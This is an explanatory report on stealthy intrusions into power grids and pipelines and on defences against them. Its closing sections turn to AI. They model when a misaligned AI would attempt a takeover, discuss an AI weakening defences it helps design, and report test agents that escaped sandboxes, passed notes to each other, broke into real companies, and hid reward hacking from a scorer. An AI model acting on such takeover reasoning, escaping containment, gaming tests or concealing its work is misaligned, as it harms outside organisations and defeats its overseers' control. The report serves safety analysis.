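The power went out as Russia began several days of missile strikes on Ukrainian cities, including the victim's. One of the attackers' files dates from 23 September, so they may have been ready 17 days before the outage and waited for the right moment. Under Axelrod and Iliev's model, attackers should wait if the stakes are about to rise. However, Proska and colleagues didn't have enough evidence to link the attack to the strikes.

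Mandiant has not published the size or length of the outage. The Record's *Ukraine energy facility took unique Sandworm hit on day of missile strikes* (2023) calls it temporary. The public learned of the method 13 months later. A detection rule released with Mandiant's report is dated February 2023, so its investigators knew of the method sooner. Nobody has said when the victim realised what had happened.

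| Attack | Method of cutting power | First known access to attack | Outage | When defenders understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Operators' remote controls | 6 to 19 months | About 225,000 customers, six hours | Visible at once; full account after two months |
| December 2016 | Purpose-built malware | About 10 months | Part of Kyiv and its region, just over an hour | Reported as an attack within a month; malware described after six |
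| October 2022 | Built-in function | At least 4 months | Not published | Method known to investigators within about four months |

### Did the built-in function save time or reduce warning?

Proska and colleagues think using the built-in function probably saved Sandworm time and resources. They estimate that the group developed the OT part of the attack in as little as two months. The three attacks in the table fit this view, but they are a very small sample. By 2022 Sandworm also had seven years of practice and was working at a wartime pace.

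Sandworm also did not move steadily from malware to built-in functions. It used the operators' own controls first, in the attack with the largest known outage, and tried custom malware again in April 2022, only six months before the October attack. The April failure may have persuaded it to change its approach, which would be adaptation, but there is no direct evidence of that, and a desire for speed would explain the choice equally well.

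A shorter preparation doesn't necessarily give defenders less warning, because they can notice only the part that happens on their own network. Sandworm could write Industroyer on its own computers, and it cut the power only 16 days after capturing the first passwords. In 2022, when it used a built-in function instead, it may have had access to the control system for three months. If those dates are right, the 2022 attack gave defenders longer to find the intruder in the control system, where finding it mattered most.

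The 2022 attack was harder to notice at the last step, when the attackers used a genuine program to send genuine commands, but the control server's antivirus logs still recorded their scripts running. In the earlier steps they used a web shell and other outside software, which defenders could have found by ordinary means. The program could send these commands because the victim ran an obsolete version of the control software. The manufacturer had switched that function off by default in 2014.

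The simpler method probably gave Sandworm less control over what happened next. In 2015 and 2016, it attacked the means of recovery as well as the breakers. In 2022, it only sent commands to the OT, then wiped computers on the office network two days later. It did not wipe the control server, although doing so would have destroyed evidence. Proska and colleagues suspect that different teams had failed to coordinate. The size of the outage is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the simpler method also limited its scale.

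### How close is Volt Typhoon to causing an outage?

Volt Typhoon has caused no publicly known disruption. Dragos (2025) reported that VOLTZITE, the overlapping group it tracks, was stealing maps of energy systems, diagrams of OT networks and operating instructions. Dragos thought the group could use this material to build a disruptive tool, but saw it using only what was already on victims' systems. Dragos placed all the group's campaigns in the first of two stages, which is intrusion. The second is developing and carrying out an attack on the controls.

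A year later Dragos moved the group to the second stage because of the pipeline intrusions, in which the hackers looked for conditions that would trigger a shutdown. They got in through cellular gateways, which connect remote equipment over the mobile phone network. Dragos (2026) warns that a company's IT staff may not know these gateways exist. It also describes a separate group that breaks into utilities and passes the access to VOLTZITE within days.

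The new label sounds more alarming than the evidence behind it. VOLTZITE has got very close to the equipment, but Dragos reports no attempt to stop a pipeline. Dragos also puts another Chinese-linked group in the second stage, even though it describes that group as "not disrupting now".

Knowing what triggers a shutdown might be enough to interrupt a pipeline once. To keep it shut, the hackers would also need to know how the staff would restart it, which controls the staff could operate by hand, and what backups were available. To damage it, the hackers would need to know how the machinery fails and what its safety systems would do. Some of this information is in configuration files and alarm data, but some may be known only to the people who run the pipeline.

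Stuxnet shows how much attackers may need to know to cause physical damage without being detected. According to Zetter, its makers built model centrifuges to test their code. The malware recorded normal readings for weeks and then played them back to the engineers while it damaged the centrifuges. The engineers knew that centrifuges were failing but couldn't find the cause. Zetter dates the first infection to late 2007, so the operation went undetected for more than two years.

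So physical damage can stay hidden, at least when it is slow enough to look like faulty equipment. But Stuxnet was custom malware, and an intruder using only the plant's own controls would probably struggle to show the staff false readings. Even custom malware can reveal an intrusion, as it did in 2017 when attackers put malware called Triton on the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant. A flaw in the malware shut the plant down and alerted the engineers.

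An attacker who wants disruption and doesn't care about being noticed needs far less. In 2021 ransomware hit the office network of Colonial Pipeline, which carried 45% of the fuel used on the American east coast. The criminals never touched the OT, but the company shut the pipeline for fear that the malware would spread there. It stayed shut for nearly a week, much longer than the Ukrainian blackouts of 2015 and 2016 lasted.

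### Would defenders have time to use a warning?

By the time the cursors moved in 2015, the first company could do very little. The third company had about half an hour, but only if somebody had understood the attack at once and persuaded it by phone to disconnect its control system. Dragos found that participants in 80% of its practice exercises struggled to detect and respond to an attack before it affected the physical process.

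A warning is most useful while the intruder is still preparing the attack. To prepare an attack like those in Ukraine, an intruder has to enter the network, cross from the office side to the OT, and study how the controls work. That can take months. In a 2025 SANS Institute survey, organisations had detected 49% of their incidents within 24 hours, though that figure excludes incidents nobody detected. A day's delay would hardly matter during the preparation, but a warning that came a day after the commands began would be useless.

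Many operators would miss the learning phase because they don't record it. Dragos's *Launched* (2026) reports adequate monitoring of OT networks in only 46% of the company's assessments. Sivesind (2026), in *OT/ICS Report*, gives a figure of under 10% for OT networks in general. That figure may be lower because companies that pay for an assessment care more about security. In 56% of Dragos's penetration tests, its testers used living-off-the-land tools without setting off an alert. CISA's red teams have had similar results on office networks.

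Even where records exist, someone has to recognise what they mean. Dragos says VOLTZITE's copying of configuration files "looks like troubleshooting". A plant could take a few minutes to check each unexpected copy against its maintenance schedule and ask the engineer whose account was used. These copies should be much rarer than the commands in the earlier false-alarm example. But 82% of the organisations Dragos studied had no clear criteria for when an odd event in the plant should lead to a cyber investigation.

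Dividing the network may give defenders more time. SANS Institute's *Top Takeaways from the Dragos 2026 OT Cybersecurity Report* says intrusions were "slower, louder, and easier to manage" where the network was well structured. This supports the exposure hypothesis, although the article gives no figures and SANS sells courses on the subject.

Defenders are less likely to notice an attack being prepared if the intruder studied the system long ago. If Volt Typhoon copied a utility's diagrams in 2024 and kept a working password, it could skip most of the visible preparation in a crisis. The best warning signs would be in the 2024 logs, but a company that keeps logs for only 90 days would have deleted them.

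## Which defences leave a quiet intruder the least room?

An intruder preparing to attack a utility has to log in, gain privileges and reach the operational technology (OT), so defenders have several chances to stop or notice them without finding any malware. The most detailed official advice is the joint guidance that CISA and its partners published in February 2024. They drew on investigations of real intrusions and on red-team tests, and warned that no measure is foolproof. In 2026 CISA added advice on unsupported edge devices, and the NSA warned about default router passwords.

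The table below sorts the main measures by what they do to an intruder who already has, or could get, a valid password.

| Measure | Main effect | Other effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer built-in tools | Detection on use | Blocks some movement | Expert advice |
| Approved programs only | Blocks outside tools | Detection on use | Expert advice |
| Phishing-resistant login | Blocks entry | Makes a stolen password useless by itself | Account studies, mostly of weaker versions |
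| Short-lived administrator rights | Shortens the life of unused access | Detection on use | Insurance claims |
| Separate administration machines | Detection on use | Blocks some password theft | Expert advice |
| Network segmentation | Blocks movement | Detection on use | Expert advice |
| Logs kept off the machine | Detection on use | Preserves evidence | Insurance claims |
| Active hunting | Detection after use | – | Case histories |
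| Replacing credentials, rebuilding machines | Shortens the life of unused access | Blocks return | Theory and expert advice |
| Decoys | Detection on use | Wastes the intruder's time | Controlled experiments |

### Restricting tools and programs

CISA advises organisations to choose a small set of administrative tools, log their use in detail, and block or raise an alert on all others. Its red teams often found powerful built-in programs open to every user, although a typical office worker never opens a command prompt. Removing office workers' access to such programs doesn't disrupt their work, and any attempt to run one then gives defenders a useful alert.

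Administrators still need some of these tools, so an intruder with an administrator's account can use them too. Keeping the list of allowed tools short still helps. If the staff manage other machines only through PowerShell, any use of PsExec is suspicious, and an intruder who wants to blend in has to use PowerShell, the tool with the most detailed logs.

Allowlisting lets a computer run only approved programs. It could have stopped the custom proxy that Volt Typhoon brought into its victims' networks, provided the rules checked more than file names, which the hackers had disguised. It doesn't stop an intruder from misusing an approved program, and Microsoft publishes a list of programs that can bypass its allowlisting. Allowlisting alone therefore pushes intruders further towards living off the land, as the adaptation hypothesis predicts. It works better alongside restrictions on the built-in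 tools, because the intruder then has fewer programs to misuse.

CISA also recommends blocking outbound internet connections from servers that don't need them, such as domain controllers. An intruder's proxy on such a server then can't connect to the intruder, and the firewall logs the attempt.

### Logins that need more than a password

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires something besides a password, such as a code from the user's phone. In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023) studied business accounts at Microsoft, where they worked. They estimated that over five months in 2022, attackers took over about 1% of accounts without MFA and 0.0079% of accounts with it, a reduction of 99.2%.

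Companies that use MFA may also be more careful in other ways, which would exaggerate the benefit. A second result is less open to that objection. MFA protected 98.6% of the 7,861 accounts that had it and where attackers had tried to use a leaked password. Codes sent by text message failed in 1.66% of cases, compared with just under 1% for Microsoft's authentication app.

Most of those attackers were probably criminals working in bulk. Meyer and colleagues cite an earlier Google study in which extra login checks stopped every automated attack but only 76% of targeted ones.

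An intruder may also need only one account. Suppose an attacker has the passwords of 100 employees, and MFA fails 1.44% of the time, independently for each account. The chance of getting into at least one account is 1 − 0.9856¹⁰⁰, or about 77%. At the 24% failure rate for Google's targeted attacks, an attacker with five passwords would have about the same chance. Real failures wouldn't be independent, but the calculation shows how a control can protect nearly every account and still let an intruder into the company.

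CISA recommends phishing-resistant MFA, such as a physical key that responds only to the genuine website. Meyer and colleagues didn't measure this kind separately, but the insurance broker Marsh McLennan did. Organisations using it were 9% less likely to suffer a breach than those with other MFA, according to Shapefin's *Marsh McLennan research finds cyber incident response planning reduces breach likelihood*.

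Even the best login check doesn't help if an intruder exploits a flaw in the VPN gateway, as Volt Typhoon usually did, or steals a session token after the user has logged in. At the invented water company, MFA would have stopped the intruder from logging in at the gateway with the contractor's leaked password, but it probably wouldn't have protected the backup account, which belonged to a program rather than a person.

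### Changing how administrators work

With just-in-time access, an administrator's account has no special rights until its owner requests them for a task, and it loses them soon afterwards. A stolen password may still work months later, but an intruder who wants to control the network with it would also have to request those rights, which leaves a record. The intruder might instead wait for the real administrator to make a request and then hijack the session, but that requires good timing and access to the right machine.

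CISA also recommends that administrators do their privileged work on separate machines that they don't use for email or browsing. Domain administrators should log in only to domain controllers, and administrative tools shouldn't leave passwords stored on the computers they connect to. An intruder who breaks into an ordinary laptop is then less likely to find an administrator's password there.

These rules also make false alarms much rarer. Detection is hard when ten malicious commands are hidden among a million harmless ones. But if a company allows domain administrators to work from only two machines, no legitimate administrator should log in from anywhere else, so even one such login justifies an investigation, however slowly the intruder works. Restricting administrators this way probably does more against a patient intruder than buying a cleverer detector. The weak point is the permitted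 machines, because an intruder who controls one looks like a legitimate administrator.

### Segmentation, logs and hunting

When segmentation, or dividing the network into sections, blocks an intruder, it can also expose them. CISA suggests investigating refused connections, such as an office computer trying to reach a database directly, after ruling out network management software that routinely makes such attempts. It also recommends making administrators reach industrial systems through a single monitored gateway. A stolen password then works only through that gateway, which defenders are already watching.

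An intruder who controls a server can often delete its logs, so CISA's first recommendation is to send copies to a separate system where nobody can alter them. If the intruder deletes entries on the server, as Volt Typhoon did, the copies survive and the mismatch is a clue. A central store can also keep records longer than a router with little memory, which matters when an intrusion lasts years.

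Hunting means searching for intruders without waiting for an alert. It is especially useful against an intruder who has gone quiet, because evidence of their earlier activity may remain. CISA gives the example of stealing the password database. The Windows program that can copy it seldom runs in normal work, and copying the database can leave traces in logs of programs started, files created and privileges used. CISA also recommends comparing each machine's software and settings with an inventory, which can reveal changes made before anyone turned on detailed logging.

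Some organisations found signs of Volt Typhoon after the 2024 advisory, which is good evidence that hunting can work when defenders know what to look for. Hunting probably works less well against a group whose habits nobody has published.

### Removing access that an intruder already has

CISA says an organisation should reset every user's password after an intruder copies the password database. The organisation also has to reset the password of an account called krbtgt, whose key Windows uses to sign the digital tickets that prove a user has logged in. An intruder with that key can forge a ticket for any user, even one who has just changed their password. Windows stores the account's previous password as well as the current one, so defenders have to reset it twice, and let the first change reach every domain controller before making the second.

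If the intruder tampered with network devices, the defender also needs to replace the passwords and keys on those devices. A defender who wants to keep watching the intruder can quietly reduce the stolen accounts' rights instead of cancelling the accounts.

CISA presents a full reset as a response to a known intrusion. Under the FlipIt model, defenders would also do one at unpredictable times, even when nobody has seen an intruder, but the case for this is theoretical. A full reset every month would be very disruptive for most organisations. Making access expire is easier in cloud services, where CISA recommends replacing access keys regularly or giving them an end date.

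### Evidence from insurance claims

For most of these measures, the only numbers come from insurers, who can compare customers' defences with their claims. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) reviewed 18 studies from universities, insurers and security companies. Reducing the number of systems and services that outsiders can attack was most strongly linked to fewer incidents, followed by installing patches quickly. One insurer found that customers running software that its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to make a claim.

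The review also covers a 2023 Marsh study comparing eleven controls. Organisations that used "hardening techniques" were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim. The ratio was 2.92 for managing privileged access, 2.23 for monitoring endpoints and 1.44 for MFA, the lowest of the eleven. MFA's low figure may be because organisations use it patchily, attackers have become more capable, or one weak account can be enough to let an attacker in.

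Two years later the order had changed. Insurance Business' *Incident response planning linked to fewer cyber insurance claims* reports that EDR ranked first among twelve controls in Marsh McLennan's new study, followed by logging and monitoring, staff training, and incident response planning. Organisations that practised their response were 13% less likely to suffer a serious incident. According to Shapefin, each additional 25% of workstations and laptops with EDR was associated with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach.

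None of this proves that the controls caused the difference. For example, *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* reports that ransomware victims with MFA paid the ransom less often than those without (69% against 81%). MFA does nothing obvious to help a company recover its files, so the likely explanation is that companies with MFA are better run in general. The 2023 Marsh study compared one control at a time, so each figure may include the effects of other controls.

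A worse problem is that claims data can miss quiet intruders. A company makes a claim after it discovers a loss, and a spy who copies some diagrams and keeps a password may never cause one. EDR could deserve to rank first against ransomware and still do little about an intruder on a router.

### What the Tularosa study found

Decoys are the only defence here that researchers have tested in controlled experiments with professionals. In *The Tularosa study*, Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues put over 130 red-team members on a simulated network, in what they believed was the largest study of its kind. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed the results for 123 of the 139 participants.

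Each tester spent a day attacking their own copy of a network with 50 real computers. The researchers asked them to imagine belonging to a hacking group with a foothold in a company, and to gather as much as they could without spoiling later operations. For about half the testers, the network also had 50 decoys that answered scans like real computers but that nobody could break into. The researchers warned some testers in each half that the network might contain deception, making four groups.

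| Group | Testers | Successful exploits reported (average) | Alerts for a common exploit on real machines (average) | Testers who took valuable files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 | 9 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 | 4 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 | 4 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 | 2 |

The decoys slowed the testers down. More than half of the commands that contained a computer's address contained a decoy's address. Every tester who faced decoys set off a decoy alert before reporting that they had broken into a real machine. That is a very good result for a defender, because legitimate users have no reason to touch a decoy, so few of the alerts should be false alarms.

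Some of the numbers are less reliable. The paper gives an average of 1.4 successful exploits for the two decoy groups combined, which doesn't fit the separate averages of 2.3 and 1.9. The difference in stolen files narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers tested many measures and left out comparisons that showed no significant difference, so a few of the significant results may be due to chance.

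#### How the warning changed behaviour

The two groups that faced decoys differed only in whether they had been warned, so comparing them is a rare direct test of what intruders do when they know about a defence.

| Average, except in the last row | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes until the first decoy alert | 20.6 | 11.7 |
| Decoys chosen as targets in the main attack tool | 1.7 | 3.4 |
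| Alerts for scanning several decoys | 412 | 543 |
| Alerts for probing one decoy closely | 892 | 711 |
| Testers who tried to log in to a decoy | 22 | 11 |

The warned testers were louder at first, as the exposure hypothesis predicts. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think these testers went looking for the deception, and one tester said as much. But half as many tried to log in to a decoy, which could be a sign of caution. The researchers think the warned testers made less progress instead, since they kept setting off decoy alerts all day. The warned testers also chose twice as many decoys as real targets, which supports that reading. Still, an intruder who scans more but logs in less would look quieter to a defender who monitors only logins.

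The wording of the warning may matter. In an earlier pilot study, testers who knew specifically about decoys began more slowly, whereas the vague warning in Tularosa seems to have made people curious. When there were no decoys, the warning had no statistically significant effect, although some testers blamed their failures on deception that didn't exist. Only one tester correctly identified any decoys, and that tester also mistook several real machines for fakes.

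Real hackers would probably have been more careful than the testers, who faced no live defenders or punishment and had one day for work that over half of them said normally takes a week or more. The testers also relied on scanning and known exploits, whereas an intruder who finds the next machine in an administrator's saved connections, as Volt Typhoon did at the water utility, might never touch a decoy computer.

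### Lures for intruders who use real tools

The Moonraker study, which Ferguson-Walter and colleagues also describe, came closer to a living-off-the-land intrusion. Its software intercepted certain ordinary commands and returned false answers. Fewer of the participants who faced this software completed their task, and those who did took longer.

In *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)*, Beltz, Chen and colleagues (2025) planted lures that exploit common errors of judgement. Over three rounds, 61 skilled participants each spent two days attacking a simulated small business with 38 machines, 13 of them on the only workable route to the most valuable data. One lure was a note offering passwords that looked like a shortcut, when a slower attack was more reliable.

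In the main comparison, participants on a network with lures directed 49.5% of their commands at machines on the true route, compared with 67.8% for those without lures. They also set off more alerts on an important early machine. But one lure on that machine was associated with fewer alerts, and accounts with names that falsely suggested administrator rights caused no clear change in how people used such accounts. Most participants got no further than the second of twelve stages, so the experiment provides little evidence about intruders deep inside a network. The researchers also tested the groups in different months, which makes the comparison weaker than Tularosa's.

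A smaller experiment casts some doubt on the psychological explanation. In *A Human Study of Cognitive Biases in Web Application Security* (2025), 17 players of hacking competitions did worse when the researchers exploited people's tendency to stop searching after one find. Trying to exploit their dislike of losses, the weakness behind the password note, had no notable effect on whether they carried on. Lures may work mainly because they look useful, regardless of which bias they target.

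For an intruder who searches files for passwords, a fake password is probably a better trap than a fake computer. If the water company had put one in its maintenance script, the first attempt to use it would have raised an alert that almost no honest employee could cause.

#### Should defenders advertise their traps?

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre ran trials of decoy products involving 121 organisations and 14 suppliers. ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics* reports that only 10% of organisations announce that they use decoys. The centre considers this a missed opportunity, because attackers who suspect deception may lose confidence. Tularosa supports announcing real decoys but offers little evidence for claiming to have decoys that don't exist. The centre also found few measurements of results and warned that badly configured decoys could give attackers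 a way in.

Defenders should keep the details of their settings secret. CISA warns that intruders may read a network's defensive settings and adjust their methods. By default, any user of a machine can read its rules for Sysmon, a Microsoft logging tool, so an intruder can find out which actions Sysmon doesn't record. CISA recommends restricting access to such settings and logging attempts to read them.

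### What can a small utility manage?

The 2024 guidance ranks its measures but doesn't estimate the money or staff time they require. Vendors charge extra for detailed logs, but staff time may be the bigger burden. If a new detection system raises ten false alarms a day and each takes fifteen minutes to check, the water company's only administrator loses two and a half hours a day and will probably start ignoring the alarms.

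Hardening can also interrupt the service it is meant to protect. An allowlist that omits one component of the pump software could stop the pumps, and a new firewall rule could block an engineer's access to them. If administrator rights need a second person's approval, someone must be available to give it when a pump fails at night. An emergency account solves that problem, but it carries the kind of permanent administrator rights an intruder wants, so any use of it should trigger an alert.

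Old OT equipment may be unable to run EDR, keep detailed logs or support MFA, and replacing it may mean replacing the machinery it controls. CISA's red teams have seen managers keep insecure old systems for business reasons, giving too little weight to their security staff's advice. A monitored gateway in front of such equipment is often the practical alternative. One advantage of OT is that a control server may run the same few programs for years, so a tested allowlist should need fewer changes than one for an office laptop.

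The water company has only one administrator, so it should start with measures that need little daily attention. It could require phishing-resistant MFA at the VPN gateway and disable the contractor's account between visits. It could use one dedicated machine for administration, let only that machine reach the pump controls, and plant one or two fake passwords. An outside service could store its most important logs and phone the company, even at night, if something serious happened.

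The intruder's easiest remaining way in might then be a flaw in the VPN gateway itself. The company would still have to install patches promptly and replace the gateway when its manufacturer stopped supplying them. If a contractor does that job, as at Littleton, the company should check that the work gets done.

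## Would an advanced AI face the same choice?

The intruders described so far were people. Some researchers also worry about a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers never intended. If those goals required control of a power grid, the AI would face much the same decision as a saboteur with a stolen password. It could act now and risk discovery, or stay quiet until its chances improved.

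### Would hardening force an early attempt?

The exposure hypothesis gives some reason for hope. If infrastructure gets harder to attack every year, a misaligned AI's chances get worse while it waits, so it has a reason to try early. An early attempt would probably fail, and the failure would warn people before a more capable system arrived.

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes one of the best-known arguments for hardening the world against AI. His *My response to AI 2027* (2025) discusses *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one of its endings, an AI kills nearly everyone in 2030 with biological weapons. Buterin objects that the scenario lets the leading AI improve enormously while everyone else's defences stay about the same. He expects better air filtering, faster detection of new viruses, and software that developers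 have already searched for flaws with AI. These wouldn't guarantee safety, but a high chance that an attack would partly fail could deter an already powerful AI from trying. He therefore expects hardening to make the AI give up on attacking rather than attack sooner.

In *Wouldn't weak AI agents provide warning?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor suggests that developers could vary each new model enough that its goals would differ from the last one's. A misaligned model that knew this would gain nothing by staying hidden, and "should shoot its shot while it can". In this argument, the model would hurry because of the developer's release schedule, not because the target had stronger defences.

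The usual reply is that a capable AI would wait until it expected to win. In *AI 2027*, the AI attacks only after its developer and the US government have come to trust it. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agreed that careful preparation could defeat any particular method of attack, but expected the most powerful AIs to stop anyone from preparing. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Abram Demski pointed out that AI systems would be developing the defences, and could develop them badly. Instead of hurrying or waiting, a misaligned AI could therefore weaken the defences it helps design, an option state hackers rarely have.

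Tom Davidson, another participant, thought such sabotage would be risky for the AI. Developers could ask human experts to list the most promising defences independently, and if the AI kept omitting good ideas, they would have evidence against it and could retrain it. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what the omissions meant. Davidson's test seems most useful for narrow technical defences, where experts can check whether a patch or sensor works, and least useful for deciding which projects to fund.

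Eliezer Yudkowsky's more basic objection was that societies seldom build defences in advance, and that even Covid-19 had not ended risky virus research. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that humanity will get only one try at aligning an AI able to overpower it. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the book's online supplement, adds that any warnings are unlikely to be clear. Models have already cheated on coding problems and lied to their testers, and development has continued. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* similarly predicts that people will lose control of AI gradually, without "blinking red lights".

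A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open whether a misaligned AI would succeed and what would happen before the first superhuman system. The timing argument depends on both questions. For example, an AI has little reason to act early if it is sure to succeed later, or to act at all if it is sure to fail.

### What the timing model predicts

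In Axelrod and Iliev's timing model, low persistence (*P*) leads an intruder to act early, and low stealth (*S*) leads it to wait. For an AI, persistence also depends on whether its goals stay the same. If retraining changes them, the model may still be running, but it will no longer use its access to pursue the old goals. Planned replacement or retraining therefore lowers *P* and favours early action, while strong detection lowers *S* and favours waiting.

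Strong detection gives the AI a reason to avoid small offences, such as reading a file it has no legitimate reason to read, and to save its access for something bigger. This is a drawback because those small offences could have alerted its developers.

In the model, an intruder may be able to use the same access repeatedly, but an AI attempting a takeover has something closer to a single try. Suppose the AI has a chance *q*₀ of succeeding now and *q*₁ next year. If *P* is the chance that its access and goals last until then, waiting is better when *P* × *q*₁ is greater than *q*₀. The numbers below are invented.

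| Situation | Success if it acts now | Success if it acts next year | *P* | Overall chance if it waits | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is growing more capable | 5% | 40% | 90% | 36% | Wait |
| The developer will probably replace it | 5% | 40% | 10% | 4% | Act now |
| Same, but half of possible successors share its goals | 5% | 40% | 55% | 22% | Wait |
| Defenders announce strong hardening for next year | 5% | 4% | 90% | 3.6% | Act now |
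| Existing hardening halves both chances | 2.5% | 20% | 90% | 18% | Wait |

Replacement makes the AI hurry only if its successor is likely to have different goals. In the third row, an AI that doesn't care whether it or its successor wins should wait, even though it will probably have been replaced by then.

Hardening changes when the AI acts only if it reduces the AI's future chances of success more than its present ones. Defenders in the fourth row are much better off than those in the first, because the AI succeeds 5% of the time instead of 36%. They would do slightly better still by installing the upgrade without announcing it, because the AI would then wait and have only a 3.6% chance of success.

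The table also assumes that the AI has nothing to lose. If it values carrying on peacefully at a tenth of what a successful takeover would bring, and failure at zero, a 5% chance of success is not worth taking. It should then never attack in the fourth row, which is Buterin's point. An AI that expects its developer to replace it next month has less to lose, so frequent replacement could weaken deterrence as well as make the AI hurry.

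METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded that the AI agents of early 2026 could start a small unauthorised operation inside an AI company with the access an employee has, but that it would probably fail once somebody investigated. This account comes from BestHub's *Can AI Go Rogue?*, a second-hand summary of METR's study.

### The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a command line, to carry out long tasks on its own. Spies have used AI agents to run espionage campaigns, but in the summer of 2026 two AI companies disclosed intrusions that no human had ordered.

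The larger one began in a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can attack software. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test and had tried to isolate the agents from the internet. The agents got out through a flaw in the service that supplied them with software packages. They then found credentials that users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, had accidentally exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to break into the company, looking for ways to cheat on the test.

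They went from running code on one server to having administrator access on several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, or about one every 12 seconds.

Some of this was living off the land. OpenAI had given many agents the same login for the package service, and in May they began using it to leave each other notes, without exploiting any flaw. This let them share files and stolen passwords. Like Volt Typhoon, though, the agents also used zero-days and brought in their own scripts.

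OpenAI had several chances to notice.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw the message board and forbidden internet access | The leaders of incident response still didn't grasp its significance in early July |
| 27 June | An alert about scanning inside the research network | Staff traced it to the test and let the test continue |
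| 5 July | An alert after the agents' traffic crashed the package service | OpenAI took the service offline and closed some routes, then resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity by internal accounts | OpenAI stopped the test and connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July |

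Hugging Face had worked out that an AI agent was responsible but not which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The company had already contacted the FBI. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff had not noticed the message board for weeks. OpenAI says the board was first noticed about two weeks after the first message.

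The agents were noisy and the monitoring detected them, but the break-in still happened. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff decided to let the test run after the June alert, which came two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's servers. The staff knew the noise came from their own test, which probably made it less alarming. That supports Yudkowsky and Soares' doubts about clear warnings more than it supports the hope that a premature attempt would settle the matter.

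#### Why the agents did it

OpenAI calls the behaviour reward hacking, which means earning a good score without doing the task as intended. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that the models probed their surroundings more during training when expected tools were missing or broken.

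This is some of the best evidence that restrictions can make an AI louder, because agents that couldn't finish a task tried more conspicuous methods. But OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded such shortcuts, so another company's model might instead report that the task was impossible.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a six-day investigation at OpenAI by three people sent by METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, about 1,200 agents used the message board during the main week, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents tried to hide their cheating from the automatic scorer but only rarely tried to deceive people. They had read a public paper about the test and wrongly concluded that the scorer would reject answers obtained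 by cheating. Believing that this defence existed was therefore enough to make them more secretive, as the adaptation hypothesis predicts, but only towards the scorer.

The investigation had serious limits. It covered one week, and the investigators couldn't question the model responsible for most of the activity. Readers in the LessWrong discussion *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* also objected that the investigators had relied on GPT-5.6 to read the transcripts, even though a version of it had taken part in the attack.

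### Accidents, shortcuts and concealment

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs, or about one in 23,500, in which its Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected, and they mostly took the real targets for part of the exercise. They got in with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords.

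These cases were closer to accidents than to the deliberate cheating at OpenAI, but not all the models stopped once they had evidence that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran before the public registry removed it about an hour later. It had considered that the internet might be real, then decided that it wasn't, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. A third, newer model broke into a company, realised it was real, and stopped. Anthropic thinks this may mean that newer models behave better, but says it would need more tests to be confident.

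Mythos 5's mistake makes it a little more plausible that a misaligned AI would attack too early. The timing models assume that an intruder knows its chances of success, but an AI that can misread its situation this badly could also overestimate them.

Neither of the first two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything. The earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found them in late July. The models apparently weren't trying to hide, so an AI can go unnoticed in an ordinary company's network without being stealthy.

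Other tests have produced clearer deception. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found agents taking unauthorised actions, including trying to trick a person into running malicious code. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) describes one agent that faked identities to plant malware and another that broke into a real website. The institute and OpenAI disclosed these cases on the same day in August.

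Deceiving someone to finish a task is deliberate, but it is different from concealing a long-term plan. Anthropic found no sign that a model in its incidents was pursuing a goal of its own, and OpenAI traced its agents' behaviour to the test. In both companies' cases, then, AI agents caused harm while trying to do what someone had asked. These cases provide little evidence about whether a misaligned AI would wait, partly because one that was waiting successfully wouldn't have caused an incident.

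### How an AI agent differs from a state hacker

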